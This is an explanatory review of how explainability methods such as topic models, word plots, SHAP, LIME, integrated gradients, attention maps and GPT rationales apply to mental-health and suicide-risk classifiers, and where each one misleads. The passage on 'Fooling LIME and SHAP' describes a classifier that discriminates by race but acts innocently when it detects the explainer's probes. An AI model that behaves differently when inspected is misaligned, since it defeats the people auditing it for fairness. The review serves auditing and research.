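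Researchers then score each person on each topic, usually as the share of their writing that belongs to it. Suppose the sleep topic accounts for 80% of all uses of "sleep" and 50% of all uses of "tired". Someone who writes 20 words, including "sleep" twice and "tired" once, gets a score of (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.105 from those words. The researchers then correlate the scores with the outcome across everyone in the study, one topic at a time, and correct for the number of topics.

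### Topics as a companion to a black box

Nilsson, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based EMA assessments help understand problematic alcohol consumption*, used topics alongside a transformer. EMA, or ecological momentary assessment, uses short surveys during daily life, here by smartphone. Over periods of two weeks, US restaurant workers wrote two or three sentences about how they felt and reported how much they had drunk. RoBERTa-base turned each answer into 1,536 numbers, and a ridge regression predicted drinking from them. Among the 492 people in this part of the study, the predictions correlated with average drinking at 0.37, while people's ratings of their own well-being correlated with it at only −0.10.

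The team saw the black-box nature of transformers as their downside and added topics for that reason. They built 200 topics from the participants' answers, leaving out the 75 most common words, and correlated them with the drinking reports. Average drinking correlated with topics about drinking yesterday (0.24), dinner with friends (0.24) and hangovers (0.20). For scores on a questionnaire about problem drinking, the correlation with the hangover topic was stronger, and a topic about the urge to drink replaced the dinner topic. People who did more of their drinking alone wrote more about feeling sad and anxious (0.29) and about hate and frustration (0.32), though that analysis included only 177 people.

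The topics help describe drinkers because they separate sociable from solitary drinking, which an average number of drinks cannot do. The introduction says the topics were meant to help understand the language "driving these predictions", but the analysis doesn't show that, because Nilsson and colleagues correlated the topics with what people drank, not with what the regression predicted. The regression may have relied on the same themes, or on features the topics cannot represent, such as word order or the common words the team removed, which probably included "I" and "not".

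The topics give reason to suspect that part of the regression's success comes from people more or less stating the answer, since some participants wrote about having been drinking when asked how they felt. Checking this would require another analysis, such as rerunning the model without those sentences.

### The Lund study of suicidality and self-harm

Word plots have a similar role in a suicide study from Lund University. Gu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Developing and Validating Language-Based Assessments for Mental Health*, summarises the study as the second of its four papers, which was still an unpublished manuscript at the time. Participants recruited online answered open questions about their general mental health, depression, anxiety, suicidality and self-harm. Experts rated each person's risk from self-reports collected over ten weeks. Gu trained the models on 641 people, registered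 them publicly and then tested them on 150 others.

| What the model used | Correlation with expert-rated suicidality | Correlation with expert-rated self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the written answers | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Only the answers on that subject | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Demographic data | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The thesis also gives correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 after correcting for unreliable measurement. These estimate how closely the two would agree without random measurement error. No real service has error-free ratings, so the uncorrected values of 0.70 and 0.68 better indicate how the models would perform.

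The thesis qualifies those figures by noting that the experts had read the participants' written answers as well as their questionnaire scores. The model and the experts were therefore working partly from the same words, so some of their agreement is about how to read them. The experts' access to the answers on depression and anxiety may also explain why adding those answers raised the correlation for suicidality from 0.57 to 0.70. That is a good result if the aim is to reproduce an expert's reading of a file, but the study did not test the models against later suicide attempts or hospital admissions.

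In the plots, words such as "planned" were associated with higher suicidality. Topics associated with suicidality included "killing" and "attempted_suicide", while those associated with self-harm included "cutting", "scratching" and "picking_skin". Gu takes these patterns as evidence of face validity, meaning that the measure appears to assess what it is supposed to, which seems fair. Gu also draws the stronger conclusion that the plots show the models captured markers consistent with clinical theory, such as hopelessness. Elsewhere in the thesis, Gu more cautiously says that models like RoBERTa remain opaque despite the visualisations, and that this opacity makes bias and failures harder to detect.

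The package, the alcohol study and the thesis also involve some of the same people. Kjell was Gu's main supervisor, and Schwartz advised on the thesis and co-authored both the package and the alcohol study. Independent groups have done less to test how useful these plots are.

### The plot would look the same with a broken classifier

The projection function in the source file takes the texts, their embeddings and a numeric outcome, but not a trained model, so its plot can't show whether a classifier works. If a student accidentally shuffled the risk ratings before training the ridge regression, so that every patient had someone else's rating, the resulting classifier would be worthless. But running the projection with the correct ratings would still produce the same plot as without the mistake, with "hopeless" at one end and "fine" at the other.

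The plot can misrepresent the classifier even when the classifier works well. The projection uses the difference between two averages, while a regression also takes into account how the embedding numbers vary together, which can reverse the sign of a weight. In the worked example, the high-risk group was 0.6 higher on the first number and 0.2 lower on the second. Suppose that, within each group, the second number nearly always falls when the first rises, by almost as much. The high-risk group's higher first number would then lead us to expect a second number about 0.5 lower. Because the second number is only 0.2 lower, it is higher than expected, and a regression could reasonably produce weights of (0.5, 0.3).

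The plot places "tired" on the low-risk side, at −0.16, but the regression, measured from the same midpoint, gives it −0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.10, so a token with that embedding raises the risk score. Some disagreements like this are likely when embeddings have 1,024 numbers that vary together in complicated ways. The link between the plot and the risk scores is even weaker if the researchers have fine-tuned the transformer but draw the plot with embeddings from the original version.

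A simple improvement is to use the classifier's predicted scores as the outcome instead of the real ratings, since the function accepts any numeric variable. The plot then shows which words go with high predictions, and a second plot using the real ratings shows which go with high risk. A word that is prominent only in the first plot is worth checking. The same comparison works for topics. Both plots still show only correlations, so "tired" might go with high predictions only because people who write it also write something else that raises the predicted score.

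### What the plots can say about one patient

To try to explain the score of the invented patient who gave away her dog, a clinician might look up the patient's words on a projection. "Fine" is on the low-risk side. "Better", from "cope better without me", probably is too, because most people who write it are describing an improvement. "Dog" may also be there, if people who mention their dogs tend to be doing well. Her message would therefore look reassuring on the plot.

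The classifier's embeddings of "fine" and "better" depend on "I say" and "without me", so it doesn't work from those positions. Looking up her words would give the clinician a false account of how the model reached her score.

Negation causes the same problem on a larger scale. When asked directly about suicide, people at low risk often answer with sentences such as "I have never planned or attempted suicide", which contain the same alarming words that people at high risk use. LDA ignores word order, so it counts "attempted" the same with or without "never". A projection does slightly better because the embedding of "attempted" differs somewhat when it follows "never", but the averaging then blends the two embeddings.

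The plots also can't explain an individual error. If the classifier gave this patient a low score and she attempted suicide the following week, reviewers would want to know which part of her message the model had missed. A projection or topic chart doesn't take her message as input, so it would look the same if her score had been high. Attribution methods such as SHAP have other problems, but they do start from one text and one score.

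A pattern across people can run in the opposite direction within one person. Nilsson and colleagues found that people who drank more than others reported slightly lower well-being (−0.10), but on days when participants drank more than they usually did, they reported slightly higher well-being (0.07). Both correlations are small. A clinician who follows the same patient from week to week needs findings about change within a person, but most word plots show differences between people.

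The plots also leave out how much the groups overlap. One of the strongest correlations between a topic and average drinking was 0.24, which is a respectable result across 492 people but means little for one person. If topic use and drinking both followed a bell curve, someone who used the topic more than average would have a 58% chance of also being an above-average drinker, compared with 50% for someone we know nothing about.

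Clinical notes are an even harder case. Levy and colleagues reached a best AUC of 0.644 on US veterans' notes. This means that when a veteran who had died was paired with one who was living, the model ranked the living veteran as higher risk roughly 36% of the time. A map of the words in notes like these could still show distinct words at each end, because it plots averages. Clustering the embeddings, which groups notes or words by similarity instead of by shared texts, has the same limitation. Because clinicians write the notes, the vocabulary would also partly reflect which patients they were already worried about.

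### Why a match with clinical theory proves little

An unsound model would very often come with as sensible a depression plot as a sound one, because the plot depends on the texts and the ratings, which are the same for both. Finding "worthless" and "lonely" at the high end of the plot is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound, though it tends to reassure researchers and probably clinicians too.

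Suppose we think a classifier has a 50% chance of reasoning soundly, and that 99% of sound classifiers and 90% of unsound ones produce a plausible plot. Seeing a plausible plot raises that chance to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. These numbers are made up, but the two rates would have to be much further apart for the plot to be strong evidence that the classifier is sound.

The way researchers collect the texts also makes a sensible plot likely. In the study of depression and worry by Gu and colleagues, the instructions asked people to describe how depressed they were and to choose stronger words if they felt more depressed, so "worthless" was almost certain to end up near the top. The thesis acknowledges that these prompts may have pushed people towards language that is easy to map onto a scale. In the suicidality study, the experts who read the answers presumably gave higher ratings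 to people who wrote about plans, so the word "planned" was bound to go with high ratings whether or not any model used it.

Showing only selected words adds to the effect. By default the package labels only a handful of words from each part of the plot, such as the most extreme, the most frequent and the most significant, and the manual describes an option to remove individual words by hand before plotting. The reason for removing a word can be innocent, such as taking out a name. But a reader who sees 20 words out of several hundred needs the full table to judge how many of the rest made no sense.

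For a stricter test, researchers could write down in advance which words they expect to appear and where. They could also show clinicians the real plot among unlabelled plots made from shuffled ratings, and count how often the clinicians pick the real one. Success would show that the pattern in the texts is recognisable and not a story made up afterwards, though it would still be evidence only about the texts.

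Plots are more informative when they show something unexpected. If the name of a hospital ward appears at the high end, the ward is linked to the ratings in the data, and a classifier trained on those data could have learned that link. This does not establish whether people notice such links in practice.

### What the plots are good for

Used as descriptions, word projections and topics can pick up things that a questionnaire can't record. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people described the hardest part of living with depression, and the most frequent answer was mental pain. Neither the official American criteria for depression nor the scales that researchers commonly use mention it. When people choose their own words, "painful" is significantly related to high depression scores. This finding, made with a method of this type, is about depression itself and doesn't depend on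 how any classifier works.

Differences in word use are even stronger evidence when researchers control the cause. Another study in Gu's thesis randomly assigned 892 people to a church, a shopping mall or a park, either in person or by video, and asked them to describe how they felt. People assigned to the park used more words for calm and awe, those assigned to the church used more spiritual words, and those assigned to the mall used more words for social tension. Because the assignment was random, the places very likely caused these differences. A model given the descriptions also identified the place better than a standard mood scale did, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.53 among those who went in person. A word plot would be a sensible check here, because if many participants had simply written "church", the model could have identified the place without using any information about mood.

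Similar checks make sense before training a suicide risk classifier. A plot can show whether people understood the question, whether they gave answers longer than one word, and whether ratings of self-harm and suicidality are associated with different words, as they were in the Lund study. If the two plots had looked the same, the experts might have been rating general distress in both cases.

Topics also have a practical advantage because they require only the texts and a score for each. A hospital that can access a GPT model only through a commercial interface can still save the scores. It could run a topic model on a few thousand past messages and correlate the topics with those scores. It might learn, for example, that messages about money get lower scores than messages about relationships. Someone would then have to read a sample of both to find out whether the people writing about money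 were really at lower risk.

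## How are single decisions explained, and are the explanations accurate?

An attribution gives each word in one text a number showing how much it raised or lowered the model's score. Software usually shows these numbers as coloured highlights or a bar chart. The two main methods in mental health research are SHAP and LIME. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*, which covers depression detection, found that 70% of studies used SHAP as their main tool and 15% used LIME. Among 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 had used SHAP, 7 LIME and 6 gradient methods.

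SHAP and LIME hide words from the classifier and record how the score changes. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations, and attention maps display weights that a transformer already computes. The highlighting looks similar whichever method produced it, but different methods can mark different words as important.

### Shapley values for "not hopeless"

The simplest approach is to remove one word, run the model again and note how the score changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) calls this occlusion and notes that it needs no access to the model's internals. Occlusion fails when a text makes the same point twice. The invented patient's message has one sentence about giving away the dog and another about the family coping better without her. Suppose the message scores 0.8 with either or both of these sentences, and 0.2 with neither. Removing just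 one doesn't change the score, so each gets a contribution of zero.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) gets around this by trying combinations. It borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. Here the words are the players and the score is the winnings. The contribution of word i in a text of n words is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

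The sum covers every set S of the other words, including the empty set. |S| is the number of words in the set, v(S) is the model's score when only those words are present, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The formula gives the average change in the score when word i is added, over every possible order of adding the words one at a time.

Suppose a classifier gives these risk scores to "not hopeless" and its parts:

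| Words present | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.2 |
| "not" | 0.2 |
| "hopeless" | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.3 |

The two words can be added in only two orders. If "not" is added first, the score doesn't change, and "hopeless" then raises it by 0.1. If "hopeless" is added first, it raises the score by 0.6, and "not" then lowers it by 0.5. The averages are (0 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = −0.25 for "not" and (0.1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = +0.35 for "hopeless". They add up to 0.10, the difference between the scores for the full text (0.3) and the empty one (0.2). The rule also fixes the problem of the two sentences, because each now gets 0.3.

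### Why a correct bar chart can still mislead

The patient denied feeling hopeless, and the model mostly handled the denial correctly, since the score rose by only 0.1. But on a bar chart, "hopeless" would have the longest bar, pointing towards high risk. A clinician in a hurry could easily conclude that the patient had expressed hopelessness and that the model had detected it.

The bars are also a poor guide to how editing the text would change the score. Removing "not" would raise the score by 0.5, although its bar is only 0.25 long, and removing "hopeless" would lower it by 0.1, not 0.35. This happens because the two words interact. By itself, "hopeless" adds 0.6 and "not" adds nothing, but together they add only 0.1, which is 0.5 less than the sum of their separate effects. Shapley's rule subtracts half of that difference from each word's contribution. *Integrating attention into explanation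 frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) mentions an extension of SHAP that reports interactions separately, but a text of 50 words has 1,225 pairs, which is too many for anyone to read.

Real texts also have too many token combinations to calculate (fifty tokens have more than a quadrillion subsets), so the software approximates. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets and estimates the contributions by regression. The "partition explainer" groups tokens, then divides each group's contribution among its members. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as Owen values, which approximate Shapley values. A display that kept "not hopeless" together would show +0.10 for the phrase and probably mislead fewer people. CHiRPE, a psychosis risk system, adapts SHAP's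 output for clinicians, but changing the format doesn't make the underlying numbers more accurate.

### LIME fits a small model around one text

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear regression to the results:

score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if its word is present in that copy and 0 if it is missing. The w's are the explanation. Copies more similar to the original count for more in the fit.

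If all four versions of "not hopeless" count equally, the regression gives −0.25 and +0.35, the same as Shapley's rule. Suppose instead that the full text has a weight of 1, the one-word versions have ½ and the empty text has ¼. The most important word is then "not":

| Method | "not" | "hopeless" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one word | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Shapley values | −0.25 | +0.35 |
| LIME with these weights | −0.33 | +0.27 |

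The rows are all correct, but they measure slightly different things about the same four scores. A clinician who sees only the highlights can't tell which of these the software measured.

LIME samples at random, so its explanations vary somewhat between runs. *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* ran LIME five times on each text and compared the lists of the ten most important words. The average overlap (shared words divided by distinct words across both lists) was 0.66 to 0.68. Two lists that share eight words have an overlap of 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, so about two of the ten words typically changed between runs.

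LIME and SHAP can work on a GPT model accessed through a commercial interface, because they need only its outputs. But if the model answers with a whole number from 0 to 3, hiding a word often leaves the rating unchanged, even when the word had almost enough influence to change it. And if the rating varies between identical runs, some of the words' apparent contributions are noise.

### Gradients depend on a baseline

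A gradient measures how fast the score would change if one of the embedding numbers changed very slightly. Computing it requires access to the model's weights. It can be misleading when the score is close to 0 or 1, because the gradient may be so small there that no word appears to matter.

Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a neutral input, the baseline, and moving towards the real text in small steps. The contribution of each embedding number is

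(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average gradient for i on the way from x′ to x

where x is the real input and x′ the baseline. Adding up the contributions of a token's embedding numbers gives one figure for the token.

The formula 0.2 + 0.6h − 0.5nh reproduces all four scores for "not hopeless", where n and h are 1 if "not" and "hopeless" are present and 0 otherwise. As n and h increase together from 0 to 1, the gradient for h (0.6 − 0.5n) averages 0.35, and the gradient for n (−0.5h) averages −0.25. These averages equal the Shapley values in this simple case. In a real transformer the two methods can give different results, partly because the points between the baseline and the text are mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any words.

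Zhou and colleagues used a row of padding tokens as their baseline, a common choice. Their model, which judged whether medical studies were rigorous, gave this blank input a probability of 11.7%. The attributions therefore explained why each text's probability differed from 11.7%, a figure with no particular meaning.

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a contribution. In a linear model with a weight of 2, a patient's embedding value of 0.3 contributes 2 × (0.3 − 0) = +0.6 relative to a baseline of 0. If the baseline is instead the average patient's value of 0.5, the contribution is 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4. Clinicians tend to compare a patient with other patients, but a blank baseline, such as 0, doesn't make that comparison.

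SHAP and LIME have a version of the same problem, because the software has to replace or delete each word it hides. Deleting "dog" from the invented message leaves "I gave the to next door", which is unlike most of the text the model saw in training. The change in the score then reflects both the missing word and the broken sentence.

Some classifiers, such as decision trees, have no usable gradient. Levy and colleagues fed averaged embeddings of US veterans' notes into decision trees and used SHAP to find the most influential numbers in the embeddings. They then scored each word by how far it diverged from the note's average on those numbers. These scores are a reasonable aid to exploration, but they are not Shapley values for words and don't estimate what the model would do without a given word.

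### Attention maps and the 2019 dispute

The model uses attention weights to set how much each token draws on the others, which makes them an attractive explanation of its decisions. RoBERTa-large has 16 sets of these weights in each of its 24 layers, so a single text produces 384 maps. Attention rollout, one of the methods in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), combines the layers into one set of weights over the words. The combined weights still have no sign, so a strongly highlighted word could have raised or lowered the score.

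In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention maps should not count as reasons for a prediction. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. They could also replace a text's attention weights with very different ones and leave the prediction almost unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained model would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention, the new weights helped a simpler network less than the original ones did. However, they found that uniform attention worked about as well as learned attention on some tasks, which is a reason to doubt attention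 maps for those tasks.

Both teams mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design, and they disagreed partly about whether an explanation has to be the only possible one. Attention alone still seems weak evidence of why a patient got a particular score, but it can be useful as part of another method. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks*, SHAP did consistently well on text. A method that combined attention with gradients performed about as well once the researchers allowed for uncertainty, and it needed far less computation.

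### The German helpline study

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* is one of the few studies to apply SHAP to real conversations with people in crisis. The researchers used 1,348 chat sessions from November 2021 to April 2022 on krisenchat, a German messaging helpline for young people. The users were 14 to 25 years old. Four of the researchers work or have worked for krisenchat.

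Three trained raters read the sessions, applied the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers reduced the scale to three categories:

- not suicidal
- suicidal ideation, meaning a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide
- advanced suicidal engagement, meaning a specific method, intent, preparation or an attempt.

The labels were therefore readings of the chat, not later events.

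XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, turned each message into 768 numbers. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then processed the messages in order, and a small final network produced a probability for each category. The team trained the model on 1,011 sessions and tested it on 337.

| Category | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not suicidal | 0.96 | 100% | 97% |
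| Suicidal ideation | 0.85 | 65% | 71% |
| Advanced engagement | 0.87 | 72% | 69% |

The transformer's average AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a model that used fixed word embeddings. It almost never classified a suicidal session as not suicidal, but it was much worse at distinguishing ideation from advanced engagement, which is arguably the harder and more urgent question for a counsellor.

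These results are probably optimistic. The team replaced any non-suicidal session that turned out to contain suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm, which made the contrast between the groups clearer than in practice. Training ended when accuracy on the test set stopped improving, so the test set was not fully independent. The researchers also duplicated sessions from the rarer categories until the test set had 420 cases, a third in each category. The 69% in the bottom row applies to that artificial mixture and would be lower on a service where advanced engagement is rarer.

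A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the sessions it rates at 70% belong to the category. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The transformer scored 0.10 and the comparison model 0.18, while predicting a probability of one third every time would score 0.22. For both suicidal categories, the transformer's probabilities were too low above 50% and too high below it. The researchers say the model needs recalibration before clinical use and that their estimates of its clinical benefit may be too high.

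Some of the printed figures can't be right. The confidence interval for ideation runs from 0.97 to 0.86 and excludes the estimate of 0.85. One component of the Brier score appears as 0.863, although its maximum in this test set is 0.222. A missing zero would explain the second error.

The SHAP analysis linked suicidal ideation to self-reference, negation, low self-esteem, an emphasis on problems and expressions of isolation. It linked advanced engagement to the same features, plus absolutist language and mentions of lethal methods and injuries. The researchers treat the match with earlier research on suicidal language as support for their results. As with the word plots, that match is weak evidence, because the Columbia scale puts sessions about lethal methods in the advanced category.

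To protect privacy, the article illustrates SHAP only with an invented chat, in which a young person wants to die after a breakup but says they have no specific plan and doubts they have the courage. The denial of a plan raises the same difficulty as "not hopeless". It also makes "negation" an awkward risk marker, because people use negation both to deny having a plan and to say that nothing will get better.

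SHAP values can be open to interpretation, as a misspelling in the vignette shows. The model gave little importance to "sschluss gemacht", a misspelling of the German for "broke up". The researchers first take this as a sign that the model copes well with typos, but later say the vignette shows that it doesn't fully capture misspelled language. A low SHAP value is compatible with both readings. Correcting the spelling and running the model again would have helped to show which is right.

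### How to test an explanation

The article doesn't report any test of whether the scores depended on the highlighted words. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a human reader, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. For example, if a classifier relied on the name of a hospital ward, highlighting "worthless" instead would be plausible but unfaithful.

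Human ratings measure only how plausible an explanation seems. In *R-GCRED*, a study of depression prediction, people rated explanations for qualities such as clarity and relevance to symptoms. SHAP averaged 3.68, LIME 3.42 and the study's own system 4.46. These ratings are useful for designing a display, but the raters could not see what the model had computed.

The usual test of an explanation's faithfulness is to delete the words it ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's score falls. Researchers call this drop comprehensiveness. They can also keep only those words and measure the drop, which they call sufficiency. If a text scores 0.8 in full, 0.3 without its top five words and 0.75 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency suggest that the explanation is faithful.

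A deletion test needs a comparison with deleting random words, since removing almost anything from a short message may change its score. It also has the broken-sentence problem, and it favors methods that also work by deleting words. *ICE* (2026) found that the result can depend on what replaces the deleted words. When other text filled the gaps, the faithfulness of attributions for the Llama 3.1 model on Hindi and Chinese texts dropped to a level the paper calls "anti-faithful".

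Researchers can test an attribution method by adding a made-up word to the high-risk training texts, confirming that the trained model responds to it, and checking whether the method ranks that word first. The right answer is known in this test, but a single odd word is much easier to find than the combinations of ordinary words that a classifier normally uses.

### What recent tests have found

The most convincing positive result on mental health text comes from Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*. They combined three transformers that sorted Reddit posts by the forum they came from, such as depression or suicidal ideation. For posts that the combination classified correctly but one of the three models did not, they used integrated gradients to find the five words on which the correct and incorrect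 models differed most. Removing those words made the combination misclassify 58% of these posts, compared with 12% when random words were removed. The attributions had evidently found words that affected the models' predictions, though the labels were forums and not clinical judgements.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, got a much worse result for one kind of classifier. They trained three BERT models to detect dementia from transcripts, tested them on 48 people describing a picture, and used integrated gradients to rank the words. In one test, they masked the words that seemed to support a dementia prediction, then restored them to see whether the prediction recovered. With half of the words masked and restored, the two ordinary classifiers scored +0.12, where a positive score means the words affected the prediction as the explanation implied. The third model, which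 filled in a missing diagnosis at the end of a prompt, scored −0.09, although it was the most accurate of the three, at 83% against 81%.

The words that seemed to push this model towards dementia included "reach" and "cookies", which come from the picture. "Okay" was among the words that seemed to push it most strongly the other way. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also ran SHAP on the model. SHAP and integrated gradients agreed on the direction of 11 out of 20 prominent words, barely more than the 10 expected by chance. The sample was small, and the researchers caution that masking half of a transcript creates an unnatural input.

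Two methods can also pass the same test and still disagree. Zhou and colleagues applied SHAP and integrated gradients to 200 medical studies. The average change in probability as they masked the ranked tokens was 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients, which is effectively a tie. Yet across about 81,000 tokens, the two sets of attributions correlated at only 0.37. A deletion test checks whether a ranking finds influential words, and more than one ranking can do that. (The team also let GPT-4o mask words, see the results and assign the contributions itself. It scored below 0.03.)

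No explanation method performs best in every case. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which included a clinical triage task, LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the paper's own variant of SHAP had the best sufficiency. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), integrated gradients beat a gradient-based version of SHAP on both measures in all four datasets, but took about ten times as long.

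Developers' tests of their own systems tend to look better. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* reports that the SHAP values of the 20 most important tokens correlated at 0.94 between runs. The drop in the model's confidence after deleting the top words correlated at 0.89 with their total SHAP value. This is encouraging, but SHAP calculates its values by hiding words, so a deletion test measures something similar to what SHAP already calculates. In *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations*, hiding LIME's top ten words lowered the model's probability by 0.21 to 0.25, but the results table gives no figure for hiding ten random words for comparison.

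Explanations may also fail to carry over to a new source of text. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) used gradients to list the ten most important words for each category on different platforms. For 14 of 16 combinations of model and category, the Kaggle and Twitter lists shared no words. The gradients may have been unreliable, or the models may have responded to different words because people write differently on Twitter. In either case, a hospital can't assume that an explanation validated on forum posts will be accurate for its patients' messages.

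### Deliberate manipulation

LIME and SHAP can also be fooled because the texts they create are unnatural. In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, using tables of data about people, such as criminal defendants. They built a classifier that discriminated by race on real people's records but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial record generated by LIME or SHAP. Because the explanations were based mostly on artificial records, they often pointed to the harmless rule.

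The same trick should also work with text, since a message with a word removed, such as "I gave the to next door", is easy to recognise as artificial. Hospitals needn't suspect developers of doing this, but they shouldn't rely only on SHAP charts to show that a classifier they buy is fair. A test using pairs of complete, natural messages that differ in a single detail would be much harder to game.

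### What an attribution can answer about one score

Suppose the invented patient's message scores 0.71 and the sentence about the dog has the highest attribution. The clinician may want to know whether the score depends on that sentence, which the software can test by removing it and running the model again. "Without this sentence, the score would be 0.52" is a true statement about the model, and it is easier to interpret than a Shapley value of 0.13. Removing whole sentences also keeps the grammar intact. The attribution still helps decide which sentences to try, because testing every combination would take too long.

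Attributions can also suggest why a classifier made an error. In *MentalRoBERTa-Caps*, LIME attributed a mental health classifier's correct classifications to phrases such as "kill myself" and some of its mistakes to words such as "Disneyland". Replacing "Disneyland" with another destination would test whether the word caused the mistake. A low attribution is harder to interpret, because the model may have processed the word incorrectly, given it little weight or used the same information from elsewhere in the message.

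Attributions don't answer questions about the patient. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis* gives the example of SHAP identifying that a patient's high depression risk "stems from" insomnia (20%), loss of pleasure (35%) and treatment history (18%). Those percentages could only be shares of a model's output relative to some baseline, so they don't mean that curing the insomnia would remove a fifth of the risk. A clinician also can't use an attribution to check whether the score of 0.71 is correct or to find out why the patient gave away the dog, which the clinician has to ask her.

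## Does a GPT model's written reason show why it gave its rating?

A GPT model can give a reason for its rating in ordinary sentences. For the invented patient who gave away her dog, it might write: "Moderate risk. She is sleeping badly, has given away a pet and believes her family would cope better without her." This reads much more like a colleague's note than a bar chart does. But the model produces these sentences as it produces all text, by predicting one token after another, and that process doesn't guarantee that they describe what led to the "moderate" rating.

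### Quotations, rationales and reasoning

A GPT model's reply can contain quotations from the patient's text, a rationale written after the rating, or reasoning written before it (often called chain of thought). These look alike, but a reader can check different things about each.

| Output | What a reader can check | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation | Whether the patient wrote those words | Whether they affected the rating |
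| Rationale | Whether its facts are true and would justify the rating | Whether the rating came from those facts |
| Reasoning | The same, and whether editing the reasoning changes the rating | Whether something unmentioned also mattered |

The order of the rating and the rationale matters because each token depends only on the text before it. A rationale written after the rating can't have influenced it, although it may still name the features that did. Reasoning written first can influence the rating, and asking for it changed the results that Thomas and colleagues got from Mixtral and that Krishnan and colleagues got from Claude Haiku. But those changes don't show that a particular rating followed from the steps in the reasoning.

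### The CLPsych 2024 competition

Much of the early work on written evidence came from a competition at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. According to *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024), teams received 162 posts by 125 users of a Reddit forum about suicide, and the risk level experts had already assigned to each user. Their systems had to highlight phrases that supported this level and write a summary of up to 300 tokens. Two graduate students in clinical psychology prepared the reference answers. Fifteen teams took part, and all ran their models on machines they controlled because the rules prohibited sending the posts to outside companies.

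The main score measured how similar the system's closest phrase was to each phrase the students had highlighted. The best team reached 0.944 out of 1. Systems can raise this score by highlighting too much, and one team's score fell from 0.910 to 0.197 when the organisers corrected for length. For the summaries, a language model estimated how far each sentence contradicted the students' version. Every team scored at least 0.873 for consistency, but a vague summary can also score well because it contradicts very little.

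These scores can't measure faithfulness, because the systems hadn't chosen the risk level and had no decision of their own to explain. Chim and colleagues caution that neither the evidence nor the summaries explain why a person is at risk.

A model can easily justify a rating that someone else made, as one competition entry shows. In *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, Blanco-Cuaresma (2024) ran small open models on a laptop and began each summary for them with a sentence stating the assigned level. The models then completed the justification, and the summaries were among the most consistent in the competition. It would have been informative to also supply the wrong level and see whether the justifications were just as fluent.

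Blanco-Cuaresma used a formal grammar that limited the highlights to words from the post, in their original order. This is a good safeguard against invented quotations. A hospital that copies the idea should also require the words in each highlight to be consecutive, since skipping one could turn "I have never planned it" into "I have planned it".

### A summary written from SHAP phrases

In *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, Preiss and Chen (2024) tried to connect the summary to a classifier. They fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa on Reddit posts, used SHAP to find the phrases that raised its risk prediction, and then used a second model, Mistral-7B, to turn those phrases into a summary of the person's emotions, thoughts, social support, mental health and other risk factors.

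The approach is sensible, but two choices weakened the summary's link to the classifier. When a user had more phrases than would fit in the prompt, Preiss and Chen kept the longest, not necessarily those with the highest SHAP values. They also told Mistral in the prompt that the phrases indicated "depressed or suicidal thoughts", so its summary was bound to describe them that way.

The classifier was right only 51% of the time on four equally common risk levels, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Yet the researchers found only one nonsensical summary among the 125 they read, and about nine in ten covered what they had asked for. A clinician reading these summaries would have had little hint that the classifier was wrong about half the time.

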